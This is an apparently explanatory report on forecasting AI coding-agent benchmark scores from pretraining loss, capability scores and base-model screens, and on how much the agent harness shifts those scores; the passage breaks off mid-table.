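# Forecasting AI agent performance from model-level metrics, and how much the harness changes it

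## Models, harnesses and the numbers to be predicted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by opening files, running commands or using a browser, and continue for many steps until it finishes a task. Engineers call this software a harness. People who want to forecast how capable agents will become usually have better data on models than on agents. A developer knows how well a model predicts text before anyone has built an agent from it, many models have published scores on question-and-answer tests, and release dates are easy to look up. Forecasts of agent capability inform both safety decisions and business plans. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists a coding-agent benchmark among the measures the company uses to track and forecast its models' ability to act autonomously.

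An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, but measuring the model alone gives no information about the harness it will later run in.

### One task from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a one-sentence request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

Codex first builds a prompt, the text that the model will read. Most of the prompt is unrelated to diagrams. It contains general instructions, some specific to the model in use, and a list of the available tools, including a shell for running commands and a tool for keeping a plan. It also describes which folders the commands may touch, includes any standing instructions from the user, and gives the current directory. The user's sentence comes last.

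The model returns some reasoning and a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model can then read the README and propose an edit. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times within a single user request. It ends when the model returns a message with no tool request, in this case a note that the diagram is in place.

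Benchmarks usually also limit the number of turns or the time an agent gets. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) allowed each model 50 turns. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, allows eight hours per task. An agent that reaches the limit one edit short of a fix fails the task, just as it would if it had never found the bug.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, put the loop into symbols. A harness consists of three procedures: C builds the context, U executes an action and updates the state, and T tests whether to stop. Starting from the task's initial state s₀, and for as long as T(sₜ) = 0, the harness repeats

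cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)

The state sₜ holds the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. C produces the context cₜ from this state. The model π is a probability distribution over responses to that context, and the action aₜ is a sample from that distribution. U executes the action in the task's environment and returns an observation oₜ and a new state. An agent is the pair (m, h) of a model m and a harness h, and the benchmark's grader gives the whole run a score between 0 and 1.

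This loop uses the model at only one point, and the model's input there is whatever C has put into the context. Two harnesses can therefore give the same model weights quite different problems from the first step.

### Where the model ends and the harness begins

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026 and credits a series of articles by Trivedy at the software company LangChain with popularising the equation agent = model + harness. Many researchers use "scaffold" to mean the same thing, though usage varies enough that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) set out to distinguish the two words. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring an agent loop, a tool interface, context management, and controls such as limits and verification,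 all operating during the task. The last condition excludes evaluation harnesses, which are separate from the agent and which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them.

A native harness comes from the same company as the model, as Claude Code does for Anthropic's Claude models and Codex does for OpenAI's. Other harnesses are neutral between developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, recommends a standardised harness for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring frontier capabilities. The SWE-bench project likewise keeps two leaderboards, a full one that accepts any system and a "bash only" one for comparing language models directly.

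For forecasting purposes, a model is a set of trained weights together with a reasoning-effort setting, which governs how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Some harnesses set or adjust the effort level themselves, in ways that an evaluator cannot correct and cannot always see, according to Epoch AI's notes on Terminal-Bench. The weights can also change while the product name stays the same. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the documentation of a public re-implementation of that benchmark, reports a score of 13.5% for GPT-5 nano in December 2025, compared with 7.9% on the official leaderboard in October with the same harness. Inspect Evals attributes the rise to an unannounced model update, though chance may account for part of it, since the benchmark had only 89 tasks.

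Weights are also trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue documents, but it has had little practice at following instructions or producing well-formed tool requests. Post-training gives it that practice through further training on instructions, demonstrations or rewards. Products such as Codex run post-trained models. Some papers use "base model" more loosely. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses it to mean whatever model the harness wraps.

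### What forecasters have, and what they want

The earliest number available is the pretraining loss. For each token in a text that the model did not train on, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A loss of 2.0 in natural-log units means the model's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4). A lower loss is better. Losses are comparable only when the text and its division into tokens are the same, so they are hard to compare across companies. They also describe the base model, before the post-training that makes an agent practical.

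Capability scores come later, once a model is usable. A forecaster estimates one number, or a few, from the model's results on many benchmarks to capture what those results have in common. Post-training affects these scores, and so does the harness if any of the benchmarks are agent benchmarks.

The coarsest predictor is a model's generation, which can be approximated by its release date or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Release date has the advantage that a forecaster can choose a date in 2028 without knowing anything about the model that will come out then. However, it is also the predictor most confounded by other factors. Harnesses improve over the same years as models, so a trend of agent scores against release date will probably reflect both improvements.

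Forecasters usually want to predict a success rate, the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. The number of attempts matters because it can change the result substantially. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each try will succeed on all three tries only 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it will succeed at least once in three tries 98% of the time.

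The other target is the task horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured as the working time a skilled human needs for the task. Evaluators estimate the horizon from the agent's success rates on tasks whose human completion times are known. The measure is attractive because it has no ceiling at 100%.

Three benchmarks supply most of the coding-agent scores that forecasters try to predict.

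SWE-bench Verified contains 500 resolved GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Human developers screened the issues for fairness. The agent sees the issue and the code but never the tests. OpenAI counts a run as a success only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before.

SWE-Bench Pro applies the same two conditions to 1,865 larger tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. Deng and colleagues report that the reference solutions average 107 lines of code across about four files.

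Terminal-Bench consists of varied technical tasks done at the command line, such as configuring a system or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a container to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. A run passes only if every test succeeds. Each evaluation pairs a harness with a model. In Terminal-Bench's instructions, the command that starts an evaluation sets the harness (`claude-code`) with one option and the model (`claude-sonnet-5`) with another.

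These targets have defects that affect the scores being forecast. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. It withdraws the company's earlier advice to use the benchmark in place of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already judged uninformative. The same article puts the best pass rate on the public tasks at 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no agent could score above about 70%, so agents must be passing some of them. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that some tests don't catch incomplete fixes.

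Chance also limits how precisely a forecast can be checked. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on one run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, has a standard error of about five percentage points. That is too much noise to distinguish a perfect forecast from one that is two points off. With 500 tasks, the standard error would be about two points.

### Ranking, score prediction and extrapolation

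"This metric predicts agent performance" can mean that it ranks models correctly, that it gives the right score for a model left out of the fit, or that it gives the right score for a model that nobody has built yet. Published claims mix these meanings, though each needs different evidence. Predicting rank requires a rank correlation. Predicting scores requires the average error, in percentage points, on held-out models. Predicting the scores of future models requires a backtest, in which the forecaster fits the method to models released before some date and checks it against later ones.

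An invented example separates them. Four models have these capability scores, and these success rates on an agent benchmark, all in one harness:

| Model | Capability score | Agent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5% |
| B | 50 | 10% |
| C | 60 | 45% |
| D | 70 | 50% |

The ranking is perfect, and a straight line through the four points explains 89% of the variance, but predictions for individual models can still be far off. Predicting model C as the midpoint between its neighbours, B and D, gives 30%, but C scored 45%. Predicting B the same way from A and C gives 25%, but B scored 10%. Each prediction misses by 15 points, on a benchmark where the best and worst models are 45 points apart.

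A fifth model, E, then arrives with a capability score of 80 and a success rate of 55%. The metric still ranks all five models correctly, but the line fitted to the first four predicted 70% for E. A forecaster working before E existed would also have had to guess its capability score. A guess of 90 would have led to a prediction of 87%, which is 32 points too high. Of that error, 17 points come from the wrong capability score and 15 from the fitted line.

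Real data can look much like this. Terminal-Bench published results for six models on both version 2.1 and the harder version 3.0. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 12 kept their order, and the three pairs that switched had been within 1.1 points of each other on the older version. As a ranking device, then, version 2.1 did well. The scores themselves fell by between 50 and 62 points. Subtracting the average fall of 58 from every model, which a forecaster could do only in hindsight, still leaves Anthropic's Fable 5, the strongest of the six, with a prediction of about 26% against an actual 34%. (The version 3.0 runs also used more than one harness: Claude Code for the Claude models, Codex for OpenAI's and Cursor's for Grok. Strictly, the list ranks agents.)

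A metric can fail even at ranking, the easiest of these tests. On SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, Deng and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4 slightly ahead of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, 42.7% to 41.8%. On 276 tasks from private company codebases, GPT-5 led 15.7% to 9.1%. With that many tasks, the private gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

The invented example kept the harness constant, which forecasters often cannot do. A metric computed from the model alone gives only one forecast per model. If the model scores differently in two harnesses, that forecast must miss at least one of the scores by half the gap or more. For GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original benchmark, OpenAI cited 2.7% in an early harness built around document retrieval and 28.3% in a later one called CodeR. Any single forecast for GPT-4 would have missed at least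 one of these scores by at least 12.8 points.

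## From pretraining loss to benchmark scores

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, so a developer can roughly estimate a large model's loss before training it by first training a series of small ones. Predicting a benchmark score from that loss is harder. Most attempts have used short question-and-answer tests, which are simpler than the tasks agents do.

### The two-step fit

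The usual method predicts the loss and then converts it into an accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's weights). They first trained small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. Training these 16 models took about 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

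Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. Bhagia and colleagues fitted A, B, α, β and E to the losses of the 16 small models.

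A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, then converts loss into accuracy:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here a and b set the top and bottom of the curve, L₀ is the loss at which it is steepest, and k controls how steep it gets. Bhagia and colleagues fitted these four numbers separately for each benchmark. They used about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They then put the large model's predicted loss into the curve to forecast its accuracy.

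These formulas use a "task loss", measured only on the text of the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, rather than the pretraining loss itself. Ordinary loss on web text gave better predictions on some benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using it reduced the prediction error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 17% of the actual score to 1.4%.

Forecasts that used the task loss were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores for both models on four of the eight benchmarks, and the average error across all eight was about 4 points. That is a good result for 1% of the compute, but Bhagia and colleagues had left out two other benchmarks because their scores were too noisy.

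The S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy causes some of the forecasting error. Suppose, for illustration, that guessing scores 25% on a benchmark and accuracy follows 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 1))), where L is the loss. A model with a loss of 1.00 scores 62.5%, but a forecaster who predicted a loss of 1.05 would predict a score of 53%, about 9 points too low. At a loss of 1.5, where the curve is nearly flat, the same 0.05 error changes the prediction by less than half a point. But the scores of small models on that flat stretch are very little help in predicting where the curve will start to rise.

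Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for skipping the loss altogether. They relate accuracy directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. Krajewski and colleagues fitted A and α for each benchmark, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for the fit. The average error was 2.0% of the actual score, compared with 6.4% for the two-step logistic method. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to small errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the loss is converted to accuracy.

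Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. Their one-step forecasts missed by more than 30 points. The two results may not conflict, because they used a different formula and extrapolated much further. Their larger target model took about 200 times the compute of the largest of their small models.

The direct method was also less accurate on some of the benchmarks closest to agents' work. Its error averaged 4.7% over the twelve benchmarks that Krajewski and colleagues used, but was 9.7% on GSM8K (maths word problems) and 13.4% on LBPP (programming problems). On HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, it was 5.1%.

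Even forecasting loss can require trying many training configurations (learning rate and similar settings) at each model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the loss formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the number of configurations tried at each size. Trying 4 or 16 did not yield a usable formula, but trying 256 did, and that formula extrapolated well to a model about eight times larger than any in the fit. For still larger models, loss estimates from separate samples of runs diverged, mostly because their values of E differed.

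### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often task scores follow loss in a way that a forecaster could extrapolate. They reused results from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had pretrained models of many sizes on several collections of web text and tested them on 46 tasks. Gadre and colleagues had proposed that scores follow

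y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the task score and x measures the loss on held-out text. If that is right, the points should lie on a straight line once the loss has been transformed in this way. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted all 46 tasks and sorted them by shape. A task counted as predictable if its points lay close to the line. They give no numerical cutoff for "close", so another analyst might sort the borderline cases differently.

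Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) passed. Among the other 28, some scores got worse as loss fell, some changed direction partway, and some were too noisy to read or had no trend. The rest stayed flat and then improved quickly, which the paper calls "breakthrough" scaling.

The 39% figure doesn't measure how often two-step forecasts succeed. The breakthrough tasks failed because an S-shaped curve describes them better than a straight line, and Bhagia and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve. Such a curve may still be hard to extrapolate, for the reason in the invented example above, but needing one isn't a failure of the two-step method itself. None of the 46 tasks was an agent task, so the figure shouldn't be applied to agent benchmarks.

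The trend also changed easily, which is more worrying for forecasters. For example, Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on a reading-comprehension task called CoQA. When they measured loss on held-out text from C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better on the task at a given loss. When they measured the same models' loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed to do better, even though the task scores were unchanged.

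They also compared ten tasks that both Gadre's group and a second group had used, and three had clearly different trends in the two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in Gadre's results but improved steadily in the second group's. The two groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the second group's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to appear.

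### Equal loss and equal capability

*Small-Scale Experiments*, which has the same lead author, relies on the finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same pretraining loss. This seems to contradict all of the above. Lourie and colleagues credit the finding to *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025).

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare models that differed in training data, tokenizer, architecture, size or training settings. For each group of models, they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, while the other changes moved it slightly or not at all. Three of their models, all with about 420 million parameters, show the pattern. Llama and Mamba are quite different architectures,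 and FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

| Model | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |

All three models have nearly the same loss on general text. The two trained on C4 also have similar loss on the test answers, despite their different architectures, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu does much better on those answers.

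However, this experiment measured loss on the correct answers, which is a weak measure of capability because a model can assign those answers more probability without getting any more questions right. One series of Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the answers followed the fitted curve throughout.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same data, tokenizer and architecture, and tested them on 12 datasets in English and Chinese. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve of score against pretraining loss, so a small model trained long enough to match a large model's loss also matched its score.

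Their results also show why most tasks can remain hard to forecast even when this is true. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions with four options each, every model scored about 25% until its loss fell to roughly 2.2, after which scores climbed. Models with equal loss had equal scores throughout, but a forecaster with only the weaker models would have seen flat scores and could not have told at what loss they would start to rise. Equal loss is therefore much more useful for comparing two ways of building a model than for predicting what a better model will be able to do.

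Later tests at small scale support the finding. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of 14 to 600 million parameters fell on one curve per task whether they had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases, which suggests that not every change to the data matters. But *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that, with the data held fixed, larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, especially once the loss was close to its minimum. The loss barely changes at that point, so it can't separate the models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) proposes task-specific measures partly to get around this.

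Differences in training data are the larger obstacle to comparing models from different companies by their loss. Even if every company published a loss on the same text, equal losses would not imply equal capabilities.

### Giving some tokens more weight

Ordinary loss counts every token equally, although predicting the next word of a stock phrase reveals less about reasoning than predicting the result of a calculation. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, replace the plain average with a weighted one:

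C = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of characters in the text, and wᵢ is the weight of token i for a particular benchmark. A logistic curve then converts C into accuracy. To find the weights, Ge and colleagues added a small trainable layer to an existing language model and used it to assign a weight to each token in 550 sample passages. They alternated between fitting the logistic curve and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. For a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, the highest weights went to tokens that a model could predict only by working through the puzzle, such as those stating who holds which ball after a series of swaps.

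They used open models from several developers, fitting the method on smaller models and testing it on larger ones. The typical error (the square root of the published mean squared error) fell from 15.5 percentage points with plain loss to 3.8 with weighted loss on MMLU, and from 27 to 8 on GSM8K. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, plain loss was slightly better, with an error of 5.6 points compared with 6.7 for weighted loss. Loss on the correct answers alone, which had worked for Bhagia and colleagues within a single family of models, did worse than plain loss on all six benchmarks.

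This is probably the best evidence that loss contains information about capability that is lost when it is averaged. But the method needs existing scores to learn the weights from, so a forecaster could not use it on a new agent benchmark where every current model scores close to zero. The sample passages also came largely from the benchmarks' own question sets.

### Why agent tasks are harder to predict

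On a question-and-answer test, each answer gets its own mark, but an agent may take dozens of steps and get one mark at the end. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, then the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
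| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |

Raising step reliability from 98% to 99.5% more than doubles the success rate on a 50-step task, yet the difference would be hard to detect on a small test of single steps. Forecasts of step reliability would therefore have to be extremely precise. If a forecaster predicted 98% and the true figure was 94%, a 4-point error like the average one in Bhagia and colleagues' study, the agent would finish under 5% of its 50-step tasks rather than the 36% the forecast implied.

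When a task requires every step to succeed, steady progress in per-step reliability can look like a sudden jump in benchmark scores. At 90% reliability per step, an agent completes about 0.5% of 50-step tasks. At 95% it completes 8%, and at 99% it completes 61%. Scores on an agent benchmark could therefore stay near zero for several generations of models while per-step reliability improves.

Real agents differ from this calculation, most obviously because they can notice and repair their mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line can run the tests, read the error message and try again. If it repairs a fraction r of its failed steps, each step's effective reliability becomes p + (1 − p)r. With p at 98%, repairing half of the failures raises the 50-step success rate from 36% to 61%, and repairing 90% of them raises it to 90%.

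Pretraining loss does not directly measure r. The harness affects r by controlling whether the model receives the test results and how many turns it has left to act on them. Post-training can change both p and r after the developer has measured the loss, which is one reason some researchers test base models on agent-like tasks instead. Krajewski and colleagues note a similar limitation of their own formulas, which they fitted only to models that had just finished pretraining.

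Failures also tend to cluster. If an agent's steps are 96% reliable on half of its 50-step tasks and perfect on the other half, its average step reliability is 98%. But it completes about 56% of the tasks, well above the 36% in the table, because the failures fall mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway. Clustering within a task can have the opposite effect, because a wrong assumption made early on stays in the context and can mislead every later step. Reliability measured on separate steps, with no earlier errors in the context, would then overstate how well the agent does late in a long run.

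## From a base model to the agent trained from it

A developer that has finished pretraining often has several checkpoints to choose from, and turning even one into an agent is expensive. Running each base model in a harness on an agent benchmark can be a poor way to choose between them. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, tried this with six base models on SWE-bench Verified. Five solved no tasks, although their post-trained versions score between 38.8% and 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six.

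Much of the problem is format, because base models have had little training in writing tool requests. Yu and colleagues gave one base model a transcript that stopped where a tool request should begin. About 48% of its responses continued in prose instead, and more than half of those made up the tool's output or the user's next message. A score of zero from such a model is very weak evidence of how well it will do once it has learned the format.

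### Ordinary tests of base models

Developers usually rely on short tests to evaluate base models. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared base models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and EvalPlus (a set of short programming problems) with the same models' SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training. The correlations were weak. Six models whose base versions scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU had SWE-bench Verified scores that spanned 30 points. GLM-4.5's base model scored below 80 on GSM8K, while those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet all three had similar SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training.

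The correlations are weak partly because most of the models chosen score between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, a range too narrow to separate them well. Including much weaker models would probably raise the correlations, but it wouldn't help a developer choose between strong ones.

Some short tests of a base model predict the trained agent's score better than others. Yu and colleagues collected ten pairs of a public base model and the post-trained model built from it. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation with the post-trained models' SWE-bench Verified scores was −0.39 for base-model scores on HumanEval and 0.09 for those on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. It was 0.76 for predicting a program's output and 0.83 for completing code that depends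 on other files in a repository.

Qin and colleagues wanted a test closer to agents' work, so they turned that work into questions a base model can answer by continuing text. They built the questions from successful trajectories (full records of agents' runs, including each thought, action and result) and human-written setup instructions. In a typical question, the model reads the first part of a run and chooses the next plan from several options. The correct option is the plan the agent followed. Some wrong options come from later in the same run. For other questions, they used a language model to create wrong options by dropping, reordering or adding steps in a correct plan. When the next step is a short command, the base model has to write it out exactly.

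APTBench has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on "deep research", which means searching the web and writing up the findings. Yu and colleagues ran it on their ten base models and compared the results with the models' SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training. The rank correlation was 0.88 for the software questions and 0.90 for the deep-research questions. Since the deep-research questions ranked coding agents just as well as the software questions did, both sets probably reflect general ability more than any particular coding skill.

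Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice software questions, largely by automated review, and judged 43% of them invalid. In one, two options have identical text but only one counts as correct. Yu and colleagues were proposing a rival test, so they had some incentive to find faults. The audit rejected 90% of the questions on handling setup errors, yet scores on these questions still ranked ten models fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.77 with post-trained performance.

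Format can also still distort a base model's score. GLM-4.5's base model reproduced none of the 241 commands in the bug-fixing part of APTBench, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air reproduced 27% of them. Yet after post-training, GLM-4.5 was among the strongest models on SWE-bench Verified in Qin and colleagues' comparison.

### The step at which the tests first pass

Yu and colleagues let a task's own tests decide which actions are correct. They begin with a run in which a strong post-trained agent solved a coding task. Write P(T) for all the code changes up to and including step T, and let V be 1 if the task's tests accept those changes and 0 if they don't. The decisive step is

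T* = min { T : V(P(T)) = 1 }

If an agent changes code at steps 6, 9 and 11, and the tests first pass after step 9, then step 9 is decisive, even if the agent tidies up the code at step 11. To find the decisive step, Yu and colleagues replay the run in a fresh copy of the repository and test the code partway through. They then look later in the run if the tests fail and earlier if they pass. This takes far fewer test runs than checking every step, but it assumes that the tests keep passing once they have passed.

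The record of everything before the decisive step then serves as the context for three screens of a base model.

Decisive-Action BPB, for "bits per byte", measures how probable the base model finds the action that the agent took at that step:

BPB = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the action, and B is the action's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps scores comparable between models from different developers. On runs from SWE-Bench Pro, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a BPB of 0.092, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, a weaker model, had a BPB of 0.149. At those rates, Qwen's base model would give a 200-byte action about 2,700 times as much probability as Nemotron's would.

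Patch MCQ is a multiple-choice question in which the base model picks a letter. The options are the agent's action and three alternatives that other models wrote and that fail the tests. Yu and colleagues repeat each question with the options in four different orders because models often favour particular letters.

To measure prefix-conditioned pass@K, the base model takes over the run at the decisive step and has up to three steps to finish. A task counts as solved if any of K attempts passes the tests. The software writes the opening characters of each tool request so that the model can't start writing prose instead, but in a trial on eight tasks, this only raised the share of usable requests from 27% to 50%.

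For the main results, the runs came from DeepSWE, a separate coding-agent benchmark. The rank correlations with post-trained scores were:

| Screen of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.833 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.945 | 0.930 |

BPB ranks the models almost perfectly but is nearly useless for telling a working fix from a broken one. When Yu and colleagues answered the DeepSWE multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the lowest BPB, they were right 27% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging BPB over all steps of a run, not just the decisive ones, also gives a rank correlation of 0.915. Most of the signal presumably comes from how well a base model predicts an agent's text in general.

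### What ten pairs can establish

Ten pairs are enough to show that a relationship exists, but too few to establish which test is best. By a standard approximation, a rank correlation of 0.96 among ten models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.84 to 0.99, which overlaps with the interval from about 0.40 to 0.96 for the repository code-completion test's correlation of 0.83. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since the ten models come from seven developers and three are NVIDIA's.

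The post-trained scores range from 38.8% to 80.6%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. A developer choosing between checkpoints will usually be comparing models with closer scores. With 32 attempts per task, the pass@K screen ranked two of the 45 pairs in the wrong order and tied two more. The post-trained scores in the two misranked pairs differed by only 0.6 and 2.1 points.

Predicted scores are less accurate than the rankings suggest. The published linear correlations imply that a straight line fitted to all ten models to predict post-trained scores from BPB typically misses by about 4 points on SWE-bench Verified and about 12 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The error would probably be larger for a model left out of the fit. Kimi K2 is one reason the errors differ between the benchmarks. Its post-trained version ranks fourth of the ten on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench,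 so no single ranking of base models could match both.

A more basic problem is that each developer did its own post-training. A company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, so the screens may partly be ranking companies. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving three base models identical further training and running them in the same harness. The models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%, the same order as the published scores of the developers' own versions. All three screens gave this order when built from SWE-Bench Pro runs, but two swapped a pair when built from DeepSWE runs. Three models would match the predicted order by chance one time in six, so this is weak support for the screens.

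### Whole tasks with a base model

The zeros at the start of this section came partly from the harness. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted existing harnesses so that base models could attempt whole tasks. Their method, ASAP, presents a run as a document resembling a work log, which the model continues. The model writes its reasoning under a Markdown heading and its commands between XML tags, and the harness adds each command's output to the log.

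Each log opens with three steps from a post-trained agent's run. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution. In ASAP, the harness also prompts the model once to edit something if it tries to submit before changing any source file, or to try another approach if it repeats the same command. If the model makes the same mistake again, the run ends.

The format had a large effect. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's base model solved 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% in the log format. Without the three opening steps, it still solved 24%. On the full benchmark, with ASAP built into a harness called SWE-agent, six base models scored between 7.1% and 37.7%, a wide enough range to compare them, although the opening steps reveal some useful information, such as which files might be relevant.

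Qin and colleagues then used ASAP to track their own model through five stages of pretraining. They measured how its ASAP results changed between the checkpoint two-thirds of the way through a stage and the one at its end, and compared this with the change in its average score on ordinary pretraining benchmarks.

| Stage | Change in ASAP success rate (points) | Change in ordinary benchmark average (points) |
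|---|---|---|
| 1: general text | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2: higher-quality text, lower learning rate | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3: first agent trajectories | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4: longer contexts | +1.10 | −0.13 |

ASAP showed clear progress in stages 1 and 3, where the average on the ordinary benchmarks barely changed. The stage 4 gain is less convincing because each success rate comes from 4,000 runs, so a difference at that level would have a standard error of about one point if the runs were independent. The ordinary benchmarks changed more in stage 2, which makes sense because the new training text included question-and-answer material.

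The model's success rate rose from 10% at the end of stage 2 to 27% at the end of stage 3. By the end of stage 2, 97% of its tool calls were already valid, so correct formatting alone had not made it a good agent. Stage 3 added both agent trajectories and longer contexts, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Qin and colleagues didn't post-train these checkpoints, so they can't tell whether a higher early ASAP score leads to a better agent later. They did give four other base models the same light training on 70,000 examples. The models' ranking didn't change, but the two weakest gained about 12 points each and the two strongest about 3, which narrowed the gap between best and worst from 27 points to 19. A forecast that added the same number of points to every base score would therefore have got most of the agents' scores wrong, even though it ranked them correctly.

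### One base model, several agents

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, varied the base model and the post-training data separately. One base model was Qwen3-30B-A3B. The other, AgentFounder, was the same model after further pretraining on about 300 billion tokens, largely synthetic agent data. They trained each on three datasets, A, B and C, which mixed ordinary conversations and web-research runs in different ways. These are the success rates on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions:

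| Post-training data | BrowseComp, Qwen3 base | BrowseComp, AgentFounder base | HLE, Qwen3 base | HLE, AgentFounder base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9% | 31.4% | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| B | 28.6% | 39.9% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
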